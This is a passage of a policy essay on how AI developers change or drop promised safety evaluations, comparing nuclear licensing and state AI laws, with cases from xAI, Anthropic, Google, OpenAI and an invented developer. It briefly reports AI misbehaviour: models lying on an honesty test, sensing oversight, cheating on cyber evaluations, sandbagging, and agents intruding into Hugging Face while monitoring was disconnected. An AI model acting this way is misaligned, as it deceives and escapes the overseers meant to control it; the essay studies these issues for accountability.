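METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Its own measurement was inconclusive, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend shows only what a typical new model can do, and a threshold is partly meant to identify atypical ones.

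METR was unusually frank in disclosing that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post and that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said the review did not change its conclusions or tone, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

xAI's handling of a bad score is harder to defend. Its framework of August 2025 contained an unusually firm pass mark, which barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that a model acting as an agent arguably poses a greater risk of escaping human control.

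Exempting a coding model from a test of honesty in conversation may be justified. But xAI had published its framework only a week earlier, and presumably wrote it with the next release in mind, so it could have included the exemption there. A reviewer who first learns of an exemption alongside a failing score should assume that the score prompted it, unless xAI can produce an earlier document showing otherwise.

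xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. That is a pass, but a reviewer should ask how much the score varies between runs and how many versions of the model xAI tried. If it tried several and reported the best, the result has the same problem as the best of three batches of pump starts.

### Anthropic and Google rewrite their promises

A company can also change a promise before the time comes to keep it. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advance faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic announced and put into effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

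Anthropic's stated reasons were that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that it might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels on its own. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive also told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

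Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months.

According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason for changing it was that it had put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models fell short of the dangerous abilities. He did not believe that the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a promise to pause can make the tests behind it less trustworthy, because the people running them know that a bad result would require a pause. One remedy is to have somebody else judge the result, but Anthropic mostly chose to make the consequences of a bad result less severe.

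In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now trust no laboratory's promises. The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what people understood the promise to mean. The company had always said that it would revise the policy, and it made this change before reaching the highest levels, which is better than changing the rule once it had to pause. But by its own account, some of its models had "clearly approached" thresholds, and it was unsure whether they had passed them. Loosening a rule while a result is in doubt is uncomfortably close to loosening it after a bad result. A reviewer should ask for Anthropic's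 last assessment under the old policy, including the doubts, and compare it with the first one under the new policy.

Google also rewrote its rule, two months after the Deep Think upgrade. Under the 2025 framework, a material increase in performance required a new risk assessment unless the old one was still appropriate. The 2026 version also requires Google to believe that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks. Google had previously given this possibility as the reason for the rule, not as a condition for applying it. Google could therefore release a future upgrade as large as February's without a full assessment if it judged, perhaps after some quick tests, that the old justification still held.

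The new version has advantages. Google now sets out a separate check, after each late stage of training, for whether a model's abilities have changed materially. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, considers the update an improvement overall and finds the risk process easier to follow. The commentary also notes that outsiders still have few ways to hold Google to account, and that this was the only version Google had published without a press release.

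These changes were part of a wider retreat. In July 2026 the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still received the highest overall grade, a C+.

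### The Deep Think upgrade under review

The reviewer's questions apply well to the Deep Think case because Google offered two sets of evidence. It first cited its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). A week after the launch, it published its evaluations of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Judging by scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the older model seems to have represented the upgraded Deep Think poorly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.1%, and the upgraded Deep Think 84.6%. On those figures, the new model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points gained, and the extra reasoning for the other 7.5. Even if Deep Think had still run on Gemini 3 Pro, the old evaluations would have represented it well only if the evaluators had given the model a similar amount of time to think.

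The jump in puzzle scores mostly did not come with a jump in danger. On Google's measure of how well a model changes people's beliefs, the new model scored the same as Gemini 3 Pro. In cyberattack tests, Deep Think did no better than the standard mode of Gemini 3.1 Pro, even with a lot of computing time. But the new model succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, that no earlier model had solved consistently. One of these tests concerned how often somebody was overseeing it. Google still placed the model below the alert threshold because it was inconsistent on other tests. The old evaluations therefore gave roughly the right overall answer, but Google had to run the new ones to know that.

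| Reviewer's question | Evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro | Evaluations of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Do they answer the same question? | Only in part. They covered the same dangers, but not what the upgrade added | Yes. Google tested mostly in Deep Think mode |
| Does the tested model represent the released one? | No. The upgrade seems to have used a newer model | Probably, if the version released on 12 February was the one that Google tested |
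| Why did Google offer this evidence? | It said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which seems to have been wrong | It said that it had followed its framework |
| What did Google disclose, and when? | It cited them after the launch, when The Midas Project asked | It published a summary a week after the launch, without the dates of the tests |

On this evidence, a reviewer should reject the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro as a substitute and provisionally accept those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A full evaluation across five kinds of danger is a lot of work to fit into one week, so Google had probably done much of it before the launch, but this is my guess and can't replace a record. Google could remove the doubt by publishing the test dates and the exact version of the model it used.

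## Record and disclose the change

A company should record each deviation when it happens, in enough detail that someone who disagrees with the decision could argue against it. On the day it runs a test, the company knows the date and the model version, the two facts missing in the Deep Think case, but it may not know them a year later. After Davis-Besse, the NRC officials who had allowed the delay gave conflicting accounts of their reasons.

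### A deviation record, filled in

Suppose an invented AI developer, Larch, promises to check whether each new model could help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. Outside biologists have written 200 unpublished questions for the purpose. Shortly before a release, some of the questions turn up on the internet and Larch drops them. Its record might look like this:

| Entry | What Larch writes |
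|---|---|
| Original wording | "Before release, we will put all 200 questions to the final model. It must answer fewer than 60 correctly." (Safety framework, version 2, section 4) |
| Change | We used 150 questions and lowered the limit from 60 to 45, which keeps it at 30%. |
| Timing | We decided on 9 March. On 4 March we had seen the results of a pilot with 40 questions, in which the model got 17 right. |
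| Reason | On 6 March a contractor found 50 of the questions on a public website. The model may have learned the answers in training. |
| Substitute evidence | On 11 March the final model got 41 of the other 150 questions right (27%). |
| Still untested | Help with experiments that have gone wrong. Nearly all the questions on this were among the 50. |
| Approved by | The head of safety, on 9 March. The head of product took no part. |
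| Dissent | One evaluator objected. In the pilot the model got 5 of 10 leaked questions right and 12 of 30 others, so she doubts that the leak explains the score. |
| Reopen if | The model gets 30% or more of 50 new questions, due by 30 June, or anyone finds that more questions leaked. |

The timing entry shows that Larch changed the test five days after seeing the model score 42% in the pilot, against a limit of 30%. Without that entry, the change would look like routine maintenance. Larch may still have been right to drop the questions, since leaked questions make a poor test.

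The record also lets a reader make calculations that Larch left out. The model would have failed the original test if it had answered 19 of the 50 leaked questions correctly, and in the pilot it got half of the leaked questions it saw right. Its 27% score is also a narrow pass, because a model that gets exactly 30% of such questions right in the long run would score 41 or lower out of 150 about a quarter of the time.

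The next step is to run the 50 leaked questions anyway, which would probably take an afternoon. If the model does much better on those than on the rest, and an older model from before the leak does not, the results support Larch's explanation. If each model scores about the same on both groups, the leak probably made little difference, and a reviewer should go back to the original 200 questions and limit.

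Some entries are easy to fill in badly. The company should copy the original wording of its promise in full, because a paraphrase tends to shift towards what the company ended up doing. The "first results" entry has to include pilots, rehearsals and anything an engineer saw on a screen. Someone other than the person who proposed the change should describe what remains untested. If nobody dissented, the entry should name the people who were asked.

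An AI developer may run hundreds of automated evaluations on each model, and writing a full record for every corrected typo would waste time. A one-line entry is enough for most changes, and a full record is needed only for changes to any test that a safety conclusion relies on. If the developer numbers all the entries in one sequence, a reviewer can at least see when one is missing.

### Who gets to see it

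US nuclear law requires the NRC to publish some proposed changes before approving them. When Southern Nuclear asked in August 2018 to use Chinese results for three of Vogtle's tests, the NRC announced the request on 25 September in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, with 30 days for comments and a chance to request a hearing. The NRC decided almost four months later. The notice of the decision names the three tests and lists the findings behind the exemption. It also includes the telephone number of an official who can answer questions, and reference numbers for finding the application and the staff's evaluation in a public database.

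Nobody commented on that request, so publishing a request doesn't guarantee that the public will scrutinize it. The NRC also blacks out some passages, as it did in the evaluation of Vogtle's cooling test, and changes that a company may make without permission appear only in periodic summaries. But anyone concerned about those three tests could have objected while the NRC could still refuse.

People who follow AI developers usually learn about a changed evaluation from a system card on the day of release, at a later date, or by asking, and they can't request a hearing.

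### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When they release a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, they must publish summaries of the risk assessments they conducted under the framework, the results, and how far outsiders were involved.

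A developer could meet all of these publication duties without mentioning a dropped test. The 30-day rule applies to the text of the framework, so a developer that skips a test without changing the text has nothing to publish under it. The summaries cover the assessments the developer conducted, so Larch could report the 150 questions and the 27% and leave out the rest. The developer also describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report, the kind of judgment that was in doubt with Deep Think.

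A developer that skips a test its framework promises would still break the law, which requires it to comply with the framework, but it doesn't have to report the breach. Larch would face greater legal risk if it then announced that it had followed its framework, since SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The law excuses such a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

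Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The Legislature cut that limit from $10 million before passing the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted law does not require these audits.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) follows California's law almost word for word on framework changes, summaries and misleading statements. One small difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles matters such as assessing thresholds, while a California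 framework need only describe how the developer approaches them. This might help reviewers, because more detail could mean more named tests and so more promises that they can check. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules, and might be able to request deviation records. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

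Illinois went further when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, highlight its requirement for a yearly independent third-party audit, which the California and New York laws lack. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must describe any "material deviations" from the law's requirements and explain the rationale for them. Those requirements include following the framework, so a dropped test could qualify. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and may not hold a financial interest in the auditor or make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

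The law has two weak points: the auditor has to interpret the word "material", and the public may learn of a change late. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. If Larch dropped its questions in March 2028 and the auditor reported the following January, the public might not read about it until February 2029, when the model could already be obsolete. The penalties match New York's.

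Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a company that changes its framework must send the new version to the European AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether it has followed the framework, including any times it did not and why. This assessment would cover Larch's missing questions. But the notification duty applies to the framework and its updates, so the AI Office might have to ask for the assessment.

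METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on that chapter, illustrates what a signatory might promise. The developer would assess a model fully before putting it on the market and again whenever the model or the assumptions behind its approval changed materially. It would also reassess its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions. Independent evaluators would test the model after release, unless it counted as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model. They would give a second opinion on the model, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether the company did what it said.

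The code is also the only one of the four texts that says much about alternative methods. Its introduction welcomes alternatives that achieve equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently. This is a sensible standard for a substitute, but the code sets no procedure for proving that a particular test meets it. The state laws let developers follow certain equivalent federal rules instead of the state rules, but that does not cover replacing one test with another.

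Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

| | If the framework changes | If one promised test is dropped or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | May break the law, but the developer need not report it |
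| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Same as California | Auditor describes it in a yearly report, if it is material |
| EU code | Developer sends the new text and its reasons to the AI Office within five business days | Developer includes it in its own assessment, at least yearly, if it departs from the framework |

None of the four specifically requires a developer that drops or replaces an individual test to tell the public or a regulator at the time. Illinois and the EU code come closest, but both apply after the change has been made. All four also depend on the framework having named the test.

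A developer can also choose which document the law applies to. Gallagher, writing for a publication linked to The Midas Project's campaign, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It is much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. If SB 53's compliance rule covers only that framework, Anthropic could depart from a test in the scaling policy without breaking the rule, though the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still apply. A reviewer who finds a broken promise should check which document contains it.

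Outside checking of AI developers may increase. In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme of independent verification organisations from 1 January, according to the California State Senate. CIO Dive reports that he signed a second bill at the same time, creating a state registry of AI auditors. A bill in the New York State Legislature would have third parties verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Another, which the New York State Senate (2026) received in May, would set minimum standards for what a framework contains. Such standards are as necessary as verification, because an auditor can only check a company against the framework it has written.

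### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI did not appear to have applied them, so in the group's view it had broken its framework and therefore the law.

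Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's response that The Midas Project had misread the framework, though the company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the system card it published with the model. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

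Under that reading, a test result was decisive, but OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy evaluations and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the field at completing tasks on its own.

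Outside critics mostly disputed the reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have updated its plan before the release or admitted to not following it. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Adler also found the wording clear. She adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

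OpenAI deserves some credit for that page. It told readers on the day of release how it interpreted the rule, which is more than Google did with Deep Think. But an interpretation first made public alongside the model it excuses invites suspicion, for the same reason as xAI's exemption for its own coding model. If OpenAI has an internal document that predates the High classification and contains the same interpretation of the sentence, it should publish it, which would largely answer the suspicion. If it doesn't, it would have been more careful to amend the framework first and give reasons, which SB 53 allows.

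The law's good-faith exception might not have helped OpenAI much, because it covers misleading statements but not failure to comply with a framework. If California had sued, a court would have had to decide what the framework meant, even if OpenAI had sincerely misread it. Losing would have cost OpenAI up to $1 million per violation, when the company was worth $730 billion by Gallagher's account.

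There seems to have been no public outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Even if the office investigated and found nothing wrong, outsiders have no finding to read, and the next developer whose framework has an ambiguous sentence has no precedent to follow.

In August 2026 a group of states wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken state and federal law when its agents intruded into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a report that earlier tests of the models found cases of disconnected monitoring systems. It also quotes a claim that OpenAI ran so many evaluations at once, and so fast, that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. If that claim is right, some deviations from test plans may go unrecorded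 because nobody at the company noticed them. Software could catch some of these by comparing each test run with its plan and flagging the differences.

### What happens when nobody checks

Nobody has counted how often AI developers depart from their promised evaluations without saying so. Researchers have counted undisclosed departures in medicine and psychology, where scientists register a plan that others can later compare with the published article.

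*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 clinical trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks, comparing the outcomes each trial had promised to measure with the ones it reported. On average, a trial correctly reported 76% of its primary outcomes (the main measures of whether a treatment works) and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying that they were new. In 58 trials (87%), the discrepancies were serious enough for the team to write to the journal asking for a correction.

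The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. All five had endorsed reporting guidelines that ask authors to disclose and explain changes to outcomes. The trials' plans were public and editors were responsible for applying the guidelines, but most of the undeclared changes still got past the editors. SB 53 has no such rule for changes to individual tests.

Psychologists have also often departed from their plans without disclosing it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined 27 studies from *Psychological Science* articles that had earned a preregistration badge. Only two studies followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations, nine disclosed none, and the rest disclosed some. The most common deviations concerned the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the statistical analysis.

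These figures don't show that the scientists were hiding bad results, because forgetting a change, or thinking it too small to mention, is enough to produce them. Some changes were probably trivial and some, like leaving out Lakens' drunk participants, would have improved the study. The psychologists were also among the first to use preregistration, and may have written plans that nobody could have followed. Most of them had volunteered for extra scrutiny, though, and still failed to disclose deviations.

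AI developers may not do better, because they have fewer people checking their work and much more money at stake. However, a large company can afford staff whose only job is to keep such records, while a small research group can't. Repeating the *COMPare* exercise on system cards would show whether developers do better, but this would be difficult now because so few of them publish the plan for a test before they run it.

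### What may stay secret

Some of what belongs in a deviation record would be dangerous to publish. Larch's questions and the model's best answers, for example, might help someone culture a virus. Publishing them would also ruin the test, because the next model could learn the answers. A detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard is useful to attackers until the developer fixes the weakness. Some trade secrets are also worth protecting.

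Very little of the record falls into these groups. Larch could publish its whole table as it stands, except perhaps the "still untested" entry, which identifies the kind of help that nobody has checked and might tempt someone to try it. Larch could replace that entry with "one of six topics", give the details to a regulator, and publish the full entry once it has run the new questions. The dates, the scores, the pass mark, the approver's name and the fact that a change was made would not help anyone make a weapon, so a company that wants to withhold them should have to explain why.

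The state laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the original for five years. Requiring a description is good, and the NRC's evaluation of the Vogtle cooling test would have been easier to follow with one. But California's SB 53 gives no official a routine right to read the original. The state does collect, and keep confidential, summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally.

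Illinois has a better arrangement. Its auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and whatever else they reasonably need. The developer may require them to read this material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes away. This resembles the NRC's audit of the Chinese test results, in which the staff read the supporting documents in an electronic reading room. Oddly, under the bill's engrossed text, state officials can ask for the audit report but may get it redacted. Under the EU code, the AI Office gets the developer's framework unredacted.

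An auditor who reads secret documents still has to tell the public something. A short statement for each withheld passage would be most useful, saying what the passage was meant to establish and whether the auditor thinks it does. For Larch this might read: "We have seen the topic that was not tested. In our view it is important, and the company should not rely on this result after 30 June." Readers would then know how much weight to put on the pass without seeing any hazardous detail. The auditor needs some expertise for this, and in biology there may be few people who could judge such a topic and don't already work for a developer.

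A company can also prove that it wrote a secret plan before the test without revealing the plan. Before the test, it runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, and posts the string publicly. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a different string. Later, the auditor can run the same calculation on the plan and check whether the result matches the posted string. The company could cheat by posting strings for several plans and showing the auditor only the one that suits it, so it needs to number the strings and account for every one, like the entries in its deviation record.

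## Should AI evaluation changes be held to the nuclear standard?

People who want AI developers to follow nuclear practice could be asking for either disclosure or prior approval. Under disclosure, a developer that changes a promised test has to say so and explain why before anyone relies on the result. Under prior approval, the developer can't rely on a substitute until an independent reviewer agrees that it supports the safety claim as well as the original test would have. Prior approval is much more demanding, and most objections to borrowing from nuclear licensing apply only to it.

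Nuclear regulators don't require prior approval for every change. At Vogtle, Southern Nuclear needed permission to change an ITAAC but could change many Tier 2 details without it. Anyone who proposes a nuclear standard for AI therefore has to say which changes would need permission and which the developer would only have to report.

### The case for disclosure

A developer wants its model to pass because a pass lets it release the model on time and with fewer safeguards. Outsiders usually can't repeat the test. They don't have the unpublished questions or the version of the model that rarely refuses, and they may lack the computing budget. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in 2026 that letting AI agents use more computing power changes the ability a test measures. This implies that an outsider who put the same questions to the same model on a smaller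 computing budget could get a lower score even if neither side made a mistake.

Undisclosed changes also hurt honest developers. Suppose developers promise to test 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and the test would fail 18 of the dangerous models and 4 of the safe ones. If the developers run every test, 78 models pass, and 2 of those (2.6%) are dangerous. Now suppose developers skip the test for half of the models that would have failed, 9 dangerous and 2 safe, and publish reassuring summaries that don't mention it. Then 89 models seem to have passed, and 11 of those (about 12%) are dangerous. A reader who can't tell which models were tested has to apply the 12% to all of them, including those from developers who kept their promises. Disclosure would let readers separate the 78 models that passed from the 11 that weren't tested.

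Anthropic at first wanted the law to require disclosure and little more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. If developers published their procedures, tests and incidents, lawmakers could later use that evidence to write better rules. But lawmakers would also need to know which tests developers had abandoned, and why. Otherwise they might require every developer to run a test that its inventor had abandoned.

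### The case for prior approval

Disclosure leaves the decision with the company that benefits from it. By the time an outsider has read a system card, customers may have been using the model for days, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI explained its reading of its own framework on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so its critics could only object afterward. If OpenAI had needed someone else's consent, they would have had that argument before the release.

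Having to ask for approval also affects what a company offers. Southern Nuclear had to produce evidence about brackets and lifting lugs because the NRC's staff could refuse its request. An AI developer that expected similar questions would probably choose a better substitute.

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. He based the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, though he thought AI might later resemble weaponisable nuclear material and need stricter rules.

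In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, setting out five principles for legislation, including testing, risk assessments and outside evaluators inside the companies. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A developer could then no longer replace one of these tests on its own authority. The testers would also sometimes need to change the tests, and would need rules for doing so.

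Prior approval does not guarantee a sound decision, since the NRC had the power to shut down Davis-Besse and let it keep running. But it does mean that a company's mistake goes ahead only if a reviewer outside the company also fails to catch it.

### Objections to prior approval

AI tests become outdated quickly, whereas a good pump test can stay useful for decades. According to AISI, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. If developers needed permission to retire each test their models had outgrown, reviewers would spend much of their time on requests with obvious answers. Some developers might keep running easy tests to avoid asking for permission.

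That is a good reason not to freeze tests, but it makes disclosure more useful, because readers can't assume this year's biology evaluation is the same as last year's. Unlike reactor builders, developers can also keep their old models and run a new test on them. Suppose every recent model scores above 95% on the old test, while five older models scored between 20% and 90%. If the new test ranks the older models in roughly the same order and separates the recent ones, it probably measures much the same ability at a higher level. A reviewer could check such a comparison fairly quickly.

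A more serious difficulty is that there is no accepted way to convert a test score into an amount of harm. Engineers at Vogtle could use known physics to calculate how much heat the exchanger had to remove to keep the fuel safe. AI developers have no similar way to calculate how many correct answers about laboratory work make an attack likely. In February 2025 AISI wrote that researchers could not yet produce "full and correct safety cases" for advanced AI. They didn't know how to word the main claim, how to measure confidence in the arguments, or how far test results would carry over to other situations. In July 2026 AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyberattack ability.

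A reviewer comparing two tests can ask the narrower question of how many dangerous models each would miss. To find out, researchers can train some models to have a dangerous ability, or to hide one, and then run both tests on them. AISI has used this kind of exercise to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability.

Comparing a substitute with the original test helps only if the original was worth running. A substitute that matches a poor test is also poor, so the reviewer has to check both against the safety claim and may conclude that neither supports it. For now this is the best argument against requiring AI developers to prove equivalence in the nuclear sense, because they can often show that a new test is no weaker than the old one but can seldom show how much safety either provides.

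Successive AI models also don't share a certified design. The NRC could accept results from Sanmen because Vogtle used the same design, but a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Each model might therefore need a largely fresh approval. But the possibility of new abilities is also a reason to be strict about old results, as the Deep Think upgrade showed. The AI reviewer's job is easier in one respect, because every copy of a model's weights is identical, while two AP1000 reactors can have valves from different makers. A result from one copy holds for the others if they have the same instructions, tools and computing time.

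A nuclear-style review could also outlast several AI models. The NRC took about seven and a half months to approve a change to Vogtle's valve tests, while OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called even six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

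Reviewing one changed test should take much less time than reviewing a reactor, and a developer could apply for the review while still training the model. A ten-day review would add little to the longer delays that Anthropic has already accepted for other reasons. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to improve its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own.

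Reviewers may be harder to find, since many of the people who could judge an AI test work for a developer or could easily get a job at one.

### An objection to both proposals

If outsiders treat every departure from a promised test as a scandal, companies will promise less. A developer that names 20 tests and reports changing four of them invites criticism it could have avoided by naming none. Disclosure rules alone could therefore make frameworks vaguer. Requiring prior approval would give companies another reason to be vague, because they would need permission to change any test they had named.

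AI companies' safety policies already allow some flexibility. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't rise. Anthropic and Google have also made their policies more flexible.

A nuclear company can't avoid scrutiny by promising less, because it needs a licence and the regulator won't grant one without the promises. AI developers don't need a licence, and the state laws that require the largest ones to publish a framework let them decide most of what goes in it.

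One solution is for a law or an industry standard to specify, at a minimum, which dangers every developer must test for and how precisely it must describe each test. Until then, the organisations that grade developers could rank a company that names 20 tests and openly changes four above one that names none. They should criticise hidden changes most harshly. This would need no legislation, although journalists might not follow the graders' example.

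### Doubts about safety cases

Both proposals rely on documents that the company writes, and some safety engineers distrust such documents. The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) notes that certification systems differ greatly in how they decide that something is safe enough and in what evidence they require. Her main worry about safety cases is confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. According to another engineer's summary on a mailing list, she has also suggested that the regulator may adopt their way of thinking when it should be opposing them.

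The usual example of a failed safety case is the Nimrod aircraft's. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's overall verdict that it was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", and he also called it a paperwork exercise. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. It cites Haddon-Cave's report as blaming the use of safety cases for the accident. Haddon-Cave's own complaint was slightly different, and concerned how engineers were using safety cases. He wanted people to remember that safety cases are for managing risk, not for assuming safety.

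Other engineers think that Leveson exaggerates. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation don't suffer from it too. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message on the same mailing list, argues that companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, with no sign of a systematic difference. It does identify one bias that the rules encourage. An international standard lets a company reuse old software as "proven in use", and the message criticizes the requirements for this as weak. This is relevant to AI reviewers because a developer that cites an older model's results is making a similar argument.

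Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take a middle position. They reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic, and in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

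If they are right about the bias, promised tests are more valuable, because a test with a fixed pass mark can produce a result that contradicts the writer's case. Anyone who shares Leveson's worry should therefore be slower to accept an argument in place of a test, trust approvals less when they are based only on the company's own account, and want the reviewer to see raw results.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports another common criticism, that the value of a safety case depends on the surrounding regulatory culture. This is a particular problem for AI, where the developer usually judges its own case.

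### Where governments, researchers and companies stand

AISI has mostly worked on how an AI safety case should be written. It began in August 2024 with plans, published on its website, to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, focusing on loss of control and autonomous models. That November it produced a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, and in May 2025 it produced an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. These documents give reviewers something to criticise, but AISI has no power to license models.

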